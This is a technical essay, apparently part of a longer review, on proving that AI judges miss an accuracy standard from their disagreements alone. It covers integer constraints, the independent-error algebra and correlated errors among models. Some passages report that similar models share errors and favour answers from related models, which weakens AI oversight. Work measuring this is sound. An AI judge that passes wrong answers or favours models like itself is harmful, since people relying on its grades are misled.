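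In general, a judge misses a per-label standard τ whenever $n_{i,\ell} < \tau q_\ell$, and proving this requires neither a second judge nor the exact total $q_\ell$. In the example, it is enough to know that at least four items are truly A. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues mention this use of a known range.

Known totals also reduce the number of evaluations. The judge who answered A four times and B six times on ten items had 35 consistent evaluations. If five items are truly A, only five remain, with scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They all satisfy

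$$c_A - c_B = n_A - q_B = 4 - 5 = -1.$$

In the December 2023 paper, Corrada-Emmanuel traces the difficulty of grading without a key to this equation, because it gives the difference between the two correct counts when the user wants their sum. Without the key totals, however, even the difference is unknown. (The printed equation has the judge's own B total where the key's should be.)

A rough idea of how many problems PaLM 2 got wrong would have been enough to catch Mistral, one of the three graders of its arithmetic. If the user had known that PaLM 2 got at least a quarter of the 281 problems wrong, they could have worked out that Mistral found at most 38% of the errors, because it marked only 27 answers incorrect. Even the exact numbers of correct and incorrect answers would not have been enough to catch GPT-4 Turbo, because its totals are compatible with marking every correct answer as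 correct.

The long-run rate of A items does not determine how many are in this test. If half of all items are truly A, a random ten-item test has exactly five A items only 25% of the time. It has three or fewer 17% of the time, in which case both judges in the first example might have passed.

### Items checked by hand

If a person checks an item with vote pattern p and finds that its true label is ℓ, then $x_{p,\ell}$ must be at least 1. Checking every item with that pattern gives the exact count.

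In the three-item test from the beginning, two judges agreed on two items and disagreed on one. Checking the disputed item leaves three of the six possible evaluations, and in all three the judge who was right about it is one point ahead. Checking an agreed item leaves four and doesn't show who did better. In longer tests too, checking every item on which two judges disagree gives the exact difference between their scores, because they are either both right or both wrong on each of the others. Their actual scores still depend on the items on which they agree.

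A few dozen checks can prove that a particular judge failed. Each incorrect answer that Mistral accepted is a miss on label A, and Mistral has at most 27 hits on that label. Finding 27 misses therefore proves that its accuracy on label A did not exceed 50%. The best answers to check are the 208 that Mistral accepted and GPT-4 Turbo rejected, of which 185 were incorrect. Checking these in random order would have turned up 27 misses after about 30 checks on average.

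This proof doesn't depend on how the person chose the items, because it concerns only mistakes that the checks found. Estimating how many mistakes are among the unchecked items would require a random sample.

### A suspect answer key

A doubtful answer key can be included in the calculation as one more judge, even when someone may have tampered with it, a case that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues mention.

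According to the October 2025 list, the MT-Bench team and GPT-4 disagree on 11 of the 25 comparisons, so they could both have 19 right, or 76%. The key derived from the human experts' votes differs from GPT-4's answers on 13 comparisons, so at least one of those two has no more than 18 right. If the user requires 76% from every member of the panel, including the key, the alarm goes off only after the key is added. The alarm doesn't show whether GPT-4, the experts' key or both fell below 76%.

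To draw a conclusion about GPT-4, the user has to limit the number of mistakes in the key. If a judge disagrees with the key on D items and the key has at most e mistakes, the judge's true number of correct answers c satisfies

$$Q - D - e \le c \le Q - D + e.$$

GPT-4 matches the experts' key on 12 of 25 comparisons. If at most five of the key's labels are wrong, GPT-4's true score is between 7 and 17, so it misses a 70% standard. If six labels could be wrong, its true score could be as high as 18, or 72%.

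### Rules the key must obey

Sometimes nobody knows any of the correct answers, but there are known rules for how the answers to different items must relate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use such rules to find mistakes in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, and an AI judge that granted bail only when a felony was added to the defendant's record. In each case a single system contradicted itself, so no second judge was needed.

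The same idea works for AI judges that compare two answers. If the user shows a judge the same pair twice, in opposite orders, and the judge picks the answer shown first both times, at least one verdict is wrong. If this happens with 20 of 100 pairs, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is at most 90%.

If the true ranking of three outputs has no ties, a judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has made at least one error. Three comparisons with two possible verdicts each give eight conceivable answer keys, but two of these are cycles, so only six remain. Under any of those six, a judge whose verdicts form a cycle has one or two comparisons right.

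Larger sets of outputs can give stronger limits. Suppose a judge compares all ten pairs of five outputs, and the outputs can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next two. Whichever output is truly best, the judge preferred two others to it, which makes two errors. Its verdicts on the remaining four outputs still contain a cycle, so at least one of those is also wrong. The judge therefore has at most 70% of the verdicts right. In general, the smallest possible number of errors is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to reverse to obtain a ranking.

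We can include this rule in the integer constraints by treating the three comparisons among each trio of outputs as one item. A judge can give this item any of eight labels, but only six of them can appear in the answer key, so the table loses two columns. For one judge that gave ten such trios the same combination of verdicts, the number of consistent evaluations drops from 19,448 to 3,003.

Real judges do break the rule. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 shows significant intransitivity as a judge, and earlier work that tried six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the AlpacaEval benchmark to look for cycles and defines transitivity as a property of preferences between models. That definition is too broad for proving errors, because a cycle proves an error only if all its comparisons concern the same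 question. Suppose models X, Y and Z answer three questions, and the true rankings, best first, are XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y on two questions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the overall results form a cycle although every verdict may be right.

A key based on experts' majority votes has a similar problem. Three experts with these three rankings would produce a cyclic majority, so the key itself can break the rule. Ties also cause trouble, because if the judge has to choose between two equally good answers, neither choice is clearly an error.

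With two labels, the votes are equally consistent with a good panel and with its mirror image, in which every judge is wrong wherever it was right. Platanios and colleagues point out that logical rules sometimes break this symmetry. For example, nothing is both a city and an animal, but many things are neither. If we reverse every answer, those things become both, which breaks the rule. Transitivity doesn't break the symmetry, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

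### Independent errors

Assumptions about how errors overlap are more powerful because they make agreement evidence of accuracy. Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 items, and the user is sure that they share at most five errors. Then each judge is right on at least 85 items, which the votes alone could not prove.

A limit on shared errors is linear in the counts, so it fits into the integer program that Corrada-Emmanuel uses. The more common assumption, that errors are independent, is not linear. It requires the error correlation of every pair of judges, and a similar quantity for every trio, to be zero on each label.

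Among items with the same true label, the share that several judges all have right is then the product of their separate accuracies. Let π be the share of truly A items, and let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ be judge i's accuracy on A and on B. With three judges, the share of items with pattern ABA is

$$\frac{n_{ABA}}{Q} = \pi\,\alpha_1(1-\alpha_2)\alpha_3 + (1-\pi)(1-\beta_1)\beta_2(1-\beta_3).$$

There are eight such equations, one for each pattern, and seven unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel solves them with computer algebra, but there is a shorter way. Code each A vote as 1 and each B vote as 0. Let D be the product of the three covariances between pairs of judges, and let T be the average, over all items, of the product of the three judges' deviations from their own mean votes. With $u_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i - 1$, independence gives

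$$D = \pi^3(1-\pi)^3(u_1u_2u_3)^2, \qquad T = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,u_1u_2u_3.$$

Eliminating the $u_i$ leaves one quadratic equation,

$$\pi(1-\pi) = \frac{D}{T^2+4D}.$$

Anyone can calculate the right-hand side from the votes. Unless T is zero, the equation has two solutions, which add up to 1, and each determines all the accuracies. The user therefore has two candidates instead of a consistent set with several dimensions. Swapping the true labels turns one candidate into the other. A judge who is 90% accurate on A and 80% accurate on B in one candidate is 20% accurate on A and 10% accurate on B in the other.

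The user needs one more fact to choose between the two candidates, which could be that most of the judges beat chance or that fewer than half of the items are truly A. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that if one judge is right on every item in one candidate and wrong on every item in the other, checking a single item by hand shows which candidate is correct for the whole panel.

### Solutions that cannot be right

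On a finite test, π is a ratio of whole numbers, $q_A/Q$. If the errors were exactly independent, the true π would solve the quadratic equation, so both solutions would be rational. A solution that is irrational, imaginary or outside the range from 0 to 1 therefore proves that the errors were not independent. Rational solutions don't prove independence, because correlated errors occasionally produce them too.

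The three graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic fail this check. For each pair, the table shows how many times both graders answered A and the number expected if their votes were unrelated.

| Pair | Both answered A | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Mistral | 12 | 14.0 |
| Claude, GPT-4 Turbo | 133 | 121.6 |
| Mistral, GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 22.5 |

One covariance is negative and two are positive, so D is negative. If the graders' errors were independent, D would contain a square and could not be negative. The formula gives π(1 − π) = 0.91, but π(1 − π) cannot exceed ¼ for any real π. This proves, without the answer key, that these graders' errors were correlated.

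### Experiments with the independent solution

In December 2023, Corrada-Emmanuel reported three tests, each with 1,000 items, of which 400 had the true label A. One test used two-norm, an artificial dataset, and the other two used UCI Adult, a collection of American income records.

| Test | Actual A items | Algebraic estimate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-norm | 400 | 362 | 443 |
| Adult, one trio of classifiers | 400 | imaginary | 582 |
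| Adult, another trio | 400 | 211 | 538 |

In the last test, the algebraic estimate of the key total is worse than the majority's, and it isn't imaginary or negative, which would have been an obvious warning. The paper still calls the evaluation successful because the algebraic estimates of the classifiers' performance are better. This is true for label B, but on label A majority voting comes closer for two of the three classifiers. For example, the second classifier's accuracy on A was 55.5%, while the algebraic estimate was 79.6% and the majority-voting estimate was 58.4%.

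In the streaming paper of June 2023, Corrada-Emmanuel trained the classifiers in each trio on separate data and separate features, and rejected trios as unsuitable when their solutions were impossible. The accuracy estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within 1%, but even small correlations remained a problem. Their effect is inversely proportional to the gap between a judge's accuracy on a label and how often the judge uses that label. For label A, this gap is $(1-\pi)u_i$. The estimate is therefore sensitive to correlations when a judge's votes are only weakly related to the true labels, or when nearly all the items have the same label.

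In the much larger 2024 experiments, Corrada-Emmanuel first tried about 100 ways to divide the features. He then trained four small neural networks to predict employment from census records, again with separate data and features for each. The networks labelled 4,000 random samples of 20,000 records each. The error correlations were around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for identical classifiers that are 60% accurate.

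One of these samples is the one for which the algebra gave 1,776 truly A records (the quadratic's other solution is 18,224). Its published counts also give the accuracies of the three networks:

| Network and label | Actual accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on A | 50.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| 1, on B | 89.8% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| 2, on A | 60.1% | 61.2% | 81.9% |
| 2, on B | 70.3% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
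| 3, on A | 68.7% | 75.0% | 84.6% |
| 3, on B | 71.2% | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The largest error is about 6 percentage points for the algebraic method and 22 for majority voting. However, these networks were built to make unrelated errors, while users of AI judges usually use existing models, which often make the same mistakes.

No exact solution is available for three labels. According to NTQR's documentation, an attempt to compute one for three judges failed on a machine with 128 GB of memory, although the developers suspect that a closed formula exists. The system has 20 unknowns, compared with seven for two labels, and renaming the true labels turns any solution into as many as six. The lack of an exact solution matters less in practice because Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which makes a similar assumption, can estimate error rates numerically for any number of labels.

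### Why exact independence is rare

The solutions were irrational in all of the 2024 experiments, including those with useful estimates, so the alarm couldn't distinguish harmless correlations from serious ones.

Arithmetic gives a reason to expect this. For two judges to be exactly uncorrelated on the truly A items, the number both judge correctly must equal $c_{1,A}\,c_{2,A}/q_A$, which is often not a whole number. Claude correctly judged 136 of the 237 incorrect answers and Mistral correctly judged 26, so exact independence would require both to be right on 14.92 items. If $q_A$ is prime, independence is possible only if at least one judge gets all or none of the A items right.

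Even when the number is whole, chance usually prevents an exact match. Suppose two judges each get 50 of 100 A items right and their errors are unrelated. The probability that both are right on exactly 25 items is about 16%. Full independence requires such a match for every pair and trio of judges, on both labels.

An irrational solution therefore provides very little information about how the judges work. It proves only that the correlations on this test were not all exactly zero, which was almost certain anyway. Statistical models avoid this problem by assuming independence only in the process that generates the errors and allowing for chance variation in the results.

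### The dispute over an earlier formula

Platanios and colleagues had published a solution for independent errors in 2014. It uses only the rates $a_{ij}$ at which pairs of classifiers agree, and gives the error rate of the first as

$$e_1 = \frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}\right).$$

Corrada-Emmanuel calls this solution incorrect. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues repeat the criticism and argue that the square root should have been a warning, since it would take an extraordinary coincidence for it to be rational every time.

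The square root is rational if $e_{ij} = e_ie_j$ over the whole test, as Platanios and colleagues assume. Then $2a_{ij}-1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$, and the expression under the root is exactly $(1-2e_1)^2$, so their formula follows from their assumption.

The substantive part of the criticism is that this is a different assumption from independence within each label. If errors are independent within each label, then

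$$e_{ij} - e_ie_j = \pi(1-\pi)(e_{i,A}-e_{i,B})(e_{j,A}-e_{j,B}),$$

where $e_{i,A}$ and $e_{i,B}$ are judge i's error rates on the two labels. The right-hand side is zero only if one of the two judges is equally accurate on both labels, or if all the items have the same label.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's synthetic example, 95% of the items are truly A and errors are independent within each label. The new formula recovers the 95% exactly. The older formula, applied to the same agreement rates, gives the estimates in the last column.

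| Judge | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | True error rate | Estimate from the 2014 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 11% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 82% | 38% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% | 28.3% | 31.9% |

The older formula is off by up to 4 points and ranks judges 1 and 3 in the wrong order. For judges that favour one label, independence within each label is the more natural assumption, but the votes don't show that it is true.

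### Imperfect references in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect reference test. They often treat the reference as the truth, which is like trusting a doubtful answer key. If they know the reference's error rates and assume that the two tests err independently, they can obtain a single estimate of the new test's accuracy. But independence is hard to defend when, for example, both tests use the same nasal swab.

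In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) drops the independence assumption and calculates the range of error rates that the data allow. The paper applies this method to BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. In the study behind its emergency authorization, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive on the reference, a PCR test. The figure in the interim results was 8.3%.

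Suppose the PCR test never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infected people. Of the 90% that PCR finds, BinaxNOW misses 15.4%, which is 13.9% of all infected people. If BinaxNOW also misses everyone PCR missed, its true miss rate is 23.9%. But BinaxNOW can't have caught many of the people PCR missed, because very few people with a negative PCR result tested positive on it. Even if all of those few were infected, the miss rate would be 20%. The true rate is therefore between 20% and 23.9%, well above both published figures.

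The reference corresponds to a judge whose accuracy on each label the user knows. Its accuracy and response totals determine the key totals, provided that it does better than chance. The equation for a single judge then fixes the relation between the two accuracies of the other judge (the new test), which leaves a line segment of possibilities. If the user knows the reference's accuracy only approximately, there is one segment for each value it could have. Obradović also shows how a milder assumption shortens the segment, namely that when the reference is wrong about someone, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error.

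The data can also contradict the assumptions. If a reference test gives false positives for 10% of healthy people and detects infection better than chance, more than 10% of participants should test positive. If they don't, either the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has distorted the sample.

Obradović's results extend beyond a study's participants to a population, which requires assuming that the participants are a random sample and using a confidence set to allow for sampling error. The integer constraints on AI judges need neither because they apply only to the test at hand. A user who wanted to make claims about later items would have to add both.

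## When the alarm stays silent, and how often real judges would trigger it

Without outside knowledge, an alarm can respond only to disagreement. If two judges answer A on every item, the alarm stays silent whatever standard they are held to, even if every item is truly B. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) raises the same problem for agreement statistics in general, because a judge that always gives the same answer looks perfectly reliable. The paper's seven AI judges scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict when an edit left the relevant quality alone, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit altered that quality. If the user knows that an edit changes the correct label, it can reveal errors that agreement statistics miss, because a judge that gives both versions the same label is wrong on at least one of them.

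### From an agreement rate to a limit

Suppose two judges agree on a share A of the items. By the disagreement bound, the less accurate judge is right on at most $(1+A)/2$ of the test. Apart from rounding, a whole-test standard τ triggers the alarm only if

$$\tau > \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

Agreement on 80% of the items therefore proves only that at least one of the two judges is at most 90% accurate. Both judges could have an accuracy of 90%, or of only 10%.

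How far this limit lies above the judges' real accuracy depends on the errors they share. Let s be the share of items on which both give the same wrong label, and d the share on which they give different wrong labels. Then

$$\frac{1+A}{2} = \text{mean accuracy of the two judges} + s + \frac{d}{2}.$$

This follows from what each item adds to the two sides. An item that both judges get right adds 1 to each side, and an item that only one gets right adds ½ to each. An item that both get wrong adds nothing to the mean accuracy, so s has to supply whatever the item adds to the left side, which is 1 if the judges give the same wrong label and ½ if they give different ones.

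With two labels, d is zero, and the limit equals the mean accuracy plus the share of items both judges get wrong. Two judges who are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors are both wrong on about 1% of the items, so any standard above 91% triggers the alarm. If they make all the same errors, the limit is 100% and no standard can trigger it.

### The graders of PaLM 2

The three models that checked PaLM 2's arithmetic show how large this gap can be, because both their votes and the answer key are available. The problems come from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of PaLM 2's step-by-step solutions. Google Research's *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* reports that the dataset's builders chose 255 solutions with a wrong final answer and only 45 with a right one, to get plenty of mistakes. At least three people looked for the first faulty step in each solution. The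 published counts cover 281 solutions.

NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes the experiment as an early trial with very little prompt engineering. It tested how easily a beginner could get three commercial models to make unrelated errors. The table shows that their errors were far from unrelated.

| Pair | Agreement | Alarm sounds above | Mean true accuracy | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
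| Claude Haiku, Mistral Large | 47.0% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo | 59.4% | 79.7% | 71.5% | 8.2% |
| Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo | 25.6% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 9.3% |

If a user had required 80% accuracy over the whole test, every pair of judges would have triggered the alarm. Each pair contains a failing judge, since Claude was right on 60.5% of the solutions, Mistral on 24.6% and GPT-4 Turbo on 82.6%. But if the user had only Claude and Mistral and required 70%, the alarm would have stayed silent, although both judges were below that standard. Claude and Mistral accepted the same 87 incorrect solutions, and they shared no other mistakes.

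### Agreement among newer models

The graders of PaLM 2 disagreed unusually often. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models follow norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same responses and agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts. Only a standard above 98.2% would trigger the alarm. On "covert" prompts, where the two models agreed least, a standard above 96.2% would trigger it. Three human annotators labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and each pair of them agreed on 90.5% to 93.2%, so the humans would trigger the alarm at a slightly lower standard than the models.

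Missing verdicts can limit a judge's possible accuracy more tightly than disagreements do. Claude Opus 4.7 returned valid verdicts on 20,621 of the benchmark's 21,600 responses. If missing verdicts count as errors, its accuracy is at most 95.5%, whatever the other judge answered. The integer constraints assume that every judge labels every item, so a user has to decide how to treat missing verdicts before running the alarm.

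*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports lower agreement rates. It compares 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten choices, from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The models answered questions instead of judging other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same. According to the paper's regressions, two average models from different companies agree on about 69% of the HELM questions and 48% of the Hugging Face questions.

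The paper also reports how often two models agree when both are wrong and when at least one is wrong. Together, these figures imply that on HELM, both models are right on about 59% of the questions, exactly one is right on about 25%, and both are wrong on about 16%, for an average accuracy of about 71%.

| Judges or models | Agreement | Alarm sounds above | Mean true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, research integrity | 96.3% | 98.2% | not known |
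| Pairs of human annotators, research integrity | 90.5–93.2% | 95.3–96.6% | not known |
| Average pair, HELM | 69% | 84% | about 71% |
| Average pair, Hugging Face | 48% | 74% | about 46% |

On both leaderboards, the disagreements reveal roughly half of the errors. The average HELM model is wrong on about 29% of the questions, but the votes of two such models prove only that the worse one is wrong on at least 16%. A user who required 80% accuracy would get no alarm from a typical pair, although the average model is only about 71% accurate.

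### Agreement statistics that do not fit the formula

The formula needs the share of all items on which two judges gave the same label, but many papers report other measures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent study of AI judges, covers 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the human labels when ties were left out. Cohen's κ, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

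Norman and colleagues explain the gap by the correction for chance, with a chance rate of about one third. But at that rate, 85% agreement gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.78,$$

not the 0.48 that they cite. A more likely explanation is that κ includes the ties and the percentage does not. A κ of 0.48 with a chance rate of one third corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all items. If we treat the human labels as a second judge, the alarm would then sound above 83%. The tie-free figure of 85% would have put the limit at 92.5%.

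JudgeBench, another benchmark in the study, has labels for objective correctness, so agreement with them measures accuracy. The judges ranged from 64.5% (Qwen 3 8B) to 96.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The main results compare each judge with the labels and not with the other judges, but they still restrict the alarm. Two judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the same items must disagree on at least $|a_1-a_2|$ of them, so the limit lies between

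$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{|a_1-a_2|}{2}.$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3 8B, this range is 80% to 84%, so a requirement of 85% would certainly trigger the alarm. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which were right on 66.7% and 66.4% of the items, the range is 67% to almost 100%. If these two judges make the same errors, the alarm would stay silent even though both are wrong on a third of the items. Having one very accurate judge on the panel makes the alarm much more sensitive, because that judge's disagreements with a weak judge come mostly from the weak judge's errors.

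A judge can also disagree with itself. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of the JudgeBench items when the two answers swapped places, so its accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 81%. Its measured accuracy was 67.6%. Repeating the question in the same order is much less useful. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, the highest in the study, although it was the least accurate judge on JudgeBench.

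### Why judges make the same mistakes

On HELM, when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors and, on Hugging Face, so do models with the same architecture or of similar size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models make more similar errors.

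The most extreme pair they mention, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, has no publicly known connection. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or about 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often over the whole test, so they disagreed on at most 18 questions. Even 18 disagreements would prove only that at least one of the models made nine or more errors, so an alarm set to require 99.9% accuracy would stay silent.

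Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, weighted by the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The correction matters because accurate models agree often even without shared errors. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of the items. Among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, similarity rose with accuracy even after this correction. Better models make fewer errors in total, but if the trend continues, an alarm will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

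Calculating $c_{\text{exp}}$ requires the models' accuracies, and therefore an answer key. A user without a key for the test can measure how similar two judges are on a labelled benchmark instead, but has to assume that the result carries over to the test.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Most ranked strong and weak models sensibly, but they passed too many wrong answers and favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). A second judge with the same leniency would agree with these verdicts.

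A medical study shows how a human judge can break such a consensus. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and independent clinicians assessed whether responses to 50 cases handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter clinician approved 26 responses, and the AI judges approved between 33 and 42. Based on these totals alone, each of the four AI judges could have been right on at least 45 cases. Including the stricter clinician lowers that number to 42. If that clinician was right every time, the most lenient AI judge was right on at most 34 cases.

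*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with one another on human rights cases far more than three human annotators did. The paper attributes this to a pattern the models share rather than to a better grasp of the cases. An alarm would therefore be more likely to go off for the human panel, even if the humans were the better judges.

### Scores, rubrics and a banned business

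In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that judges often agree because they all respond to polish. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, a total of 105,600 evaluations. One answer pitched investors on a Chinese company that would tutor schoolchildren for profit. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, and neither objected that China had banned this business in 2021.

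Song and colleagues then told the judges to write down relevant knowledge and their own scoring criteria before grading. Claude's score fell to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9. If 8 is the pass mark, Claude and Gemini agree in the first round, so comparing them does not trigger the alarm. In the second round they disagree, so at least one judge must be wrong about whether the pitch should pass.

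The paper reports correlations, which cannot be converted into an alarm limit. If one judge always scores answers one point higher than another, their correlation is 1, but they never give the same score. For single answers, the average correlation was 0.72. With the new procedure, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by another. Song and colleagues see this as evidence that much of the earlier agreement was superficial.

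The drop occurred partly because each judge wrote its own criteria. In a separate comparison, just giving the judges the same names for the criteria restored 62% of the total agreement. Judges with the same instructions may share errors, so varying the instructions might make the alarm more sensitive. But the judges may then be answering different questions, in which case their disagreements don't prove that any of them is wrong.

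### When there is no single correct answer

The alarm proves that no answer key would let every judge meet the standard, so at least one judge failed, provided the test has a correct key. Corrada-Emmanuel stresses that logic cannot establish that such a key exists. For example, two people who prefer different answers to a request for a poem may both have good reasons.

The constraints can allow for a limited number of such cases. Suppose two judges disagree on D of Q items, and the user accepts that up to m of these have two defensible answers. At least D − m disagreements still contain an error, so the less accurate judge has at most

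$$Q - \left\lceil \frac{D-m}{2} \right\rceil$$

items right. The alarm remains valid with this higher limit, provided that m is large enough.

Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a use for disagreement among the experts who write answer keys. Papers usually report how often the experts agree, so readers have to guess whether 80% agreement, for example, is good enough. Under the proposal, papers would instead publish the highest accuracy that all the experts could have reached on every label, assuming a correct key exists. This figure would stand in for the unknown error in the key.

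The October 2025 list shows that the two human panels, the benchmark's team and outside experts, disagreed on 11 of the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. The highest score both panels could have reached is therefore 19 out of 25, or 76%. The highest accuracy both could have reached on every label separately is two thirds, which requires an answer key with one A, 15 Bs and nine ties. With that key, the experts are right on the A, 14 of the Bs and six of the ties, and the team is right on the A, ten of the Bs and seven of the ties.

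Such a figure can be more informative than an agreement rate. Suppose a large panel chooses between two labels, and two randomly chosen members agree 80% of the time. If every item divides the panel about 89 to 11, the worst member's accuracy could be as high as 89%. If the panel instead splits evenly on 40% of the items and is unanimous on the rest, the agreement rate is still 80%, but the worst member's accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

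However, the figure is too optimistic as a measure of error in the key, because it is the best case that the votes allow. Experts who copy one another would score 100%. Adding an expert can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so papers with larger panels would tend to look worse. A team could also improve its figure by recruiting people who think alike. Teams would at least have to report the number of experts and how independently they worked.

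Legitimate differences of opinion cause a deeper problem. Suppose two experts disagree on 40% of the items because one always prefers the shorter of two good answers and the other always prefers the more detailed one. The published figure would be 80%, based on a key that marks the shorter answer correct on half of the disputed items and the more detailed one correct on the other half. Neither expert holds that standard. Each could be 100% correct under a key that matched their own preference, so describing them as at most 80% accurate would be misleading.

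Results from Song and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether judges disagree because of error or taste. When the judges had to draw on knowledge of the field, the correlation between their scores rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing but fell by 0.06 for literature. Disagreement that disappears when people have more information was probably error. If it persists, it may be a matter of taste, and researchers could then publish separate answer keys for the main points of view.

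### What a sounding alarm leaves open

A sounding alarm does not identify which judge missed the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the failing judge can change from one assumed set of answer-key totals to another.

This makes it risky to respond to an alarm by removing the judge that disagrees with the others. Suppose a panel has Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B, whose accuracies on JudgeBench were 96.4%, 64.5% and 65.6%. At a required accuracy of 85%, the alarm sounds because Gemini disagrees with the other two so often. If the user drops Gemini, the alarm may stop, because the two weak judges could have made nearly the same mistakes. Choosing judges because they agree would have the same effect on a larger scale.

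The alarm also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, and the judges may be wrong on many of the items they agree on. The errors could come from a misleading prompt, a bias towards longer answers, deliberate manipulation or a badly written test. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke alarm, which cannot determine what is burning or how to put it out.

A judge that fails this test may not fail the next one. A judge that is right 95% of the time in the long run will make two or more errors, and so score 90% or less, on about 26% of random 20-item tests. An alarm can therefore correctly indicate that a judge fell below a 95% standard on one such test even though the judge meets that standard in general.

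### How little testing there has been

Apart from simulations, the published demonstrations of the alarm with language-model judges use two small datasets, the 281 arithmetic solutions and the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. The first comes from one informal trial with three judges, on a sample deliberately made to contain far more wrong solutions than right ones. The second involves one language model and the benchmark's own team.

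The MT-Bench data are also inconsistent. The September 2025 paper has GPT-4 right on 15 of the 25 comparisons, while the list in the October paper shows 12. The September paper concludes that an alarm would sound at a standard of 50%, and the October paper concludes that one would sound at any standard above 46%, but the response totals support neither conclusion. Corrada-Emmanuel presents the example as an illustration and says it cannot establish whether the alarms make AI systems safer.

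Neither dataset can show how often an alarm would catch a failing panel in practice. Measuring that would require item-by-item votes from many judges on tests with reliable keys. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their study, including those on JudgeBench. Once those are public, anyone could take the 210 possible pairs of the 21 judges on each benchmark and count how many contain a judge below 80%, and how many of those would trigger an alarm at that standard.
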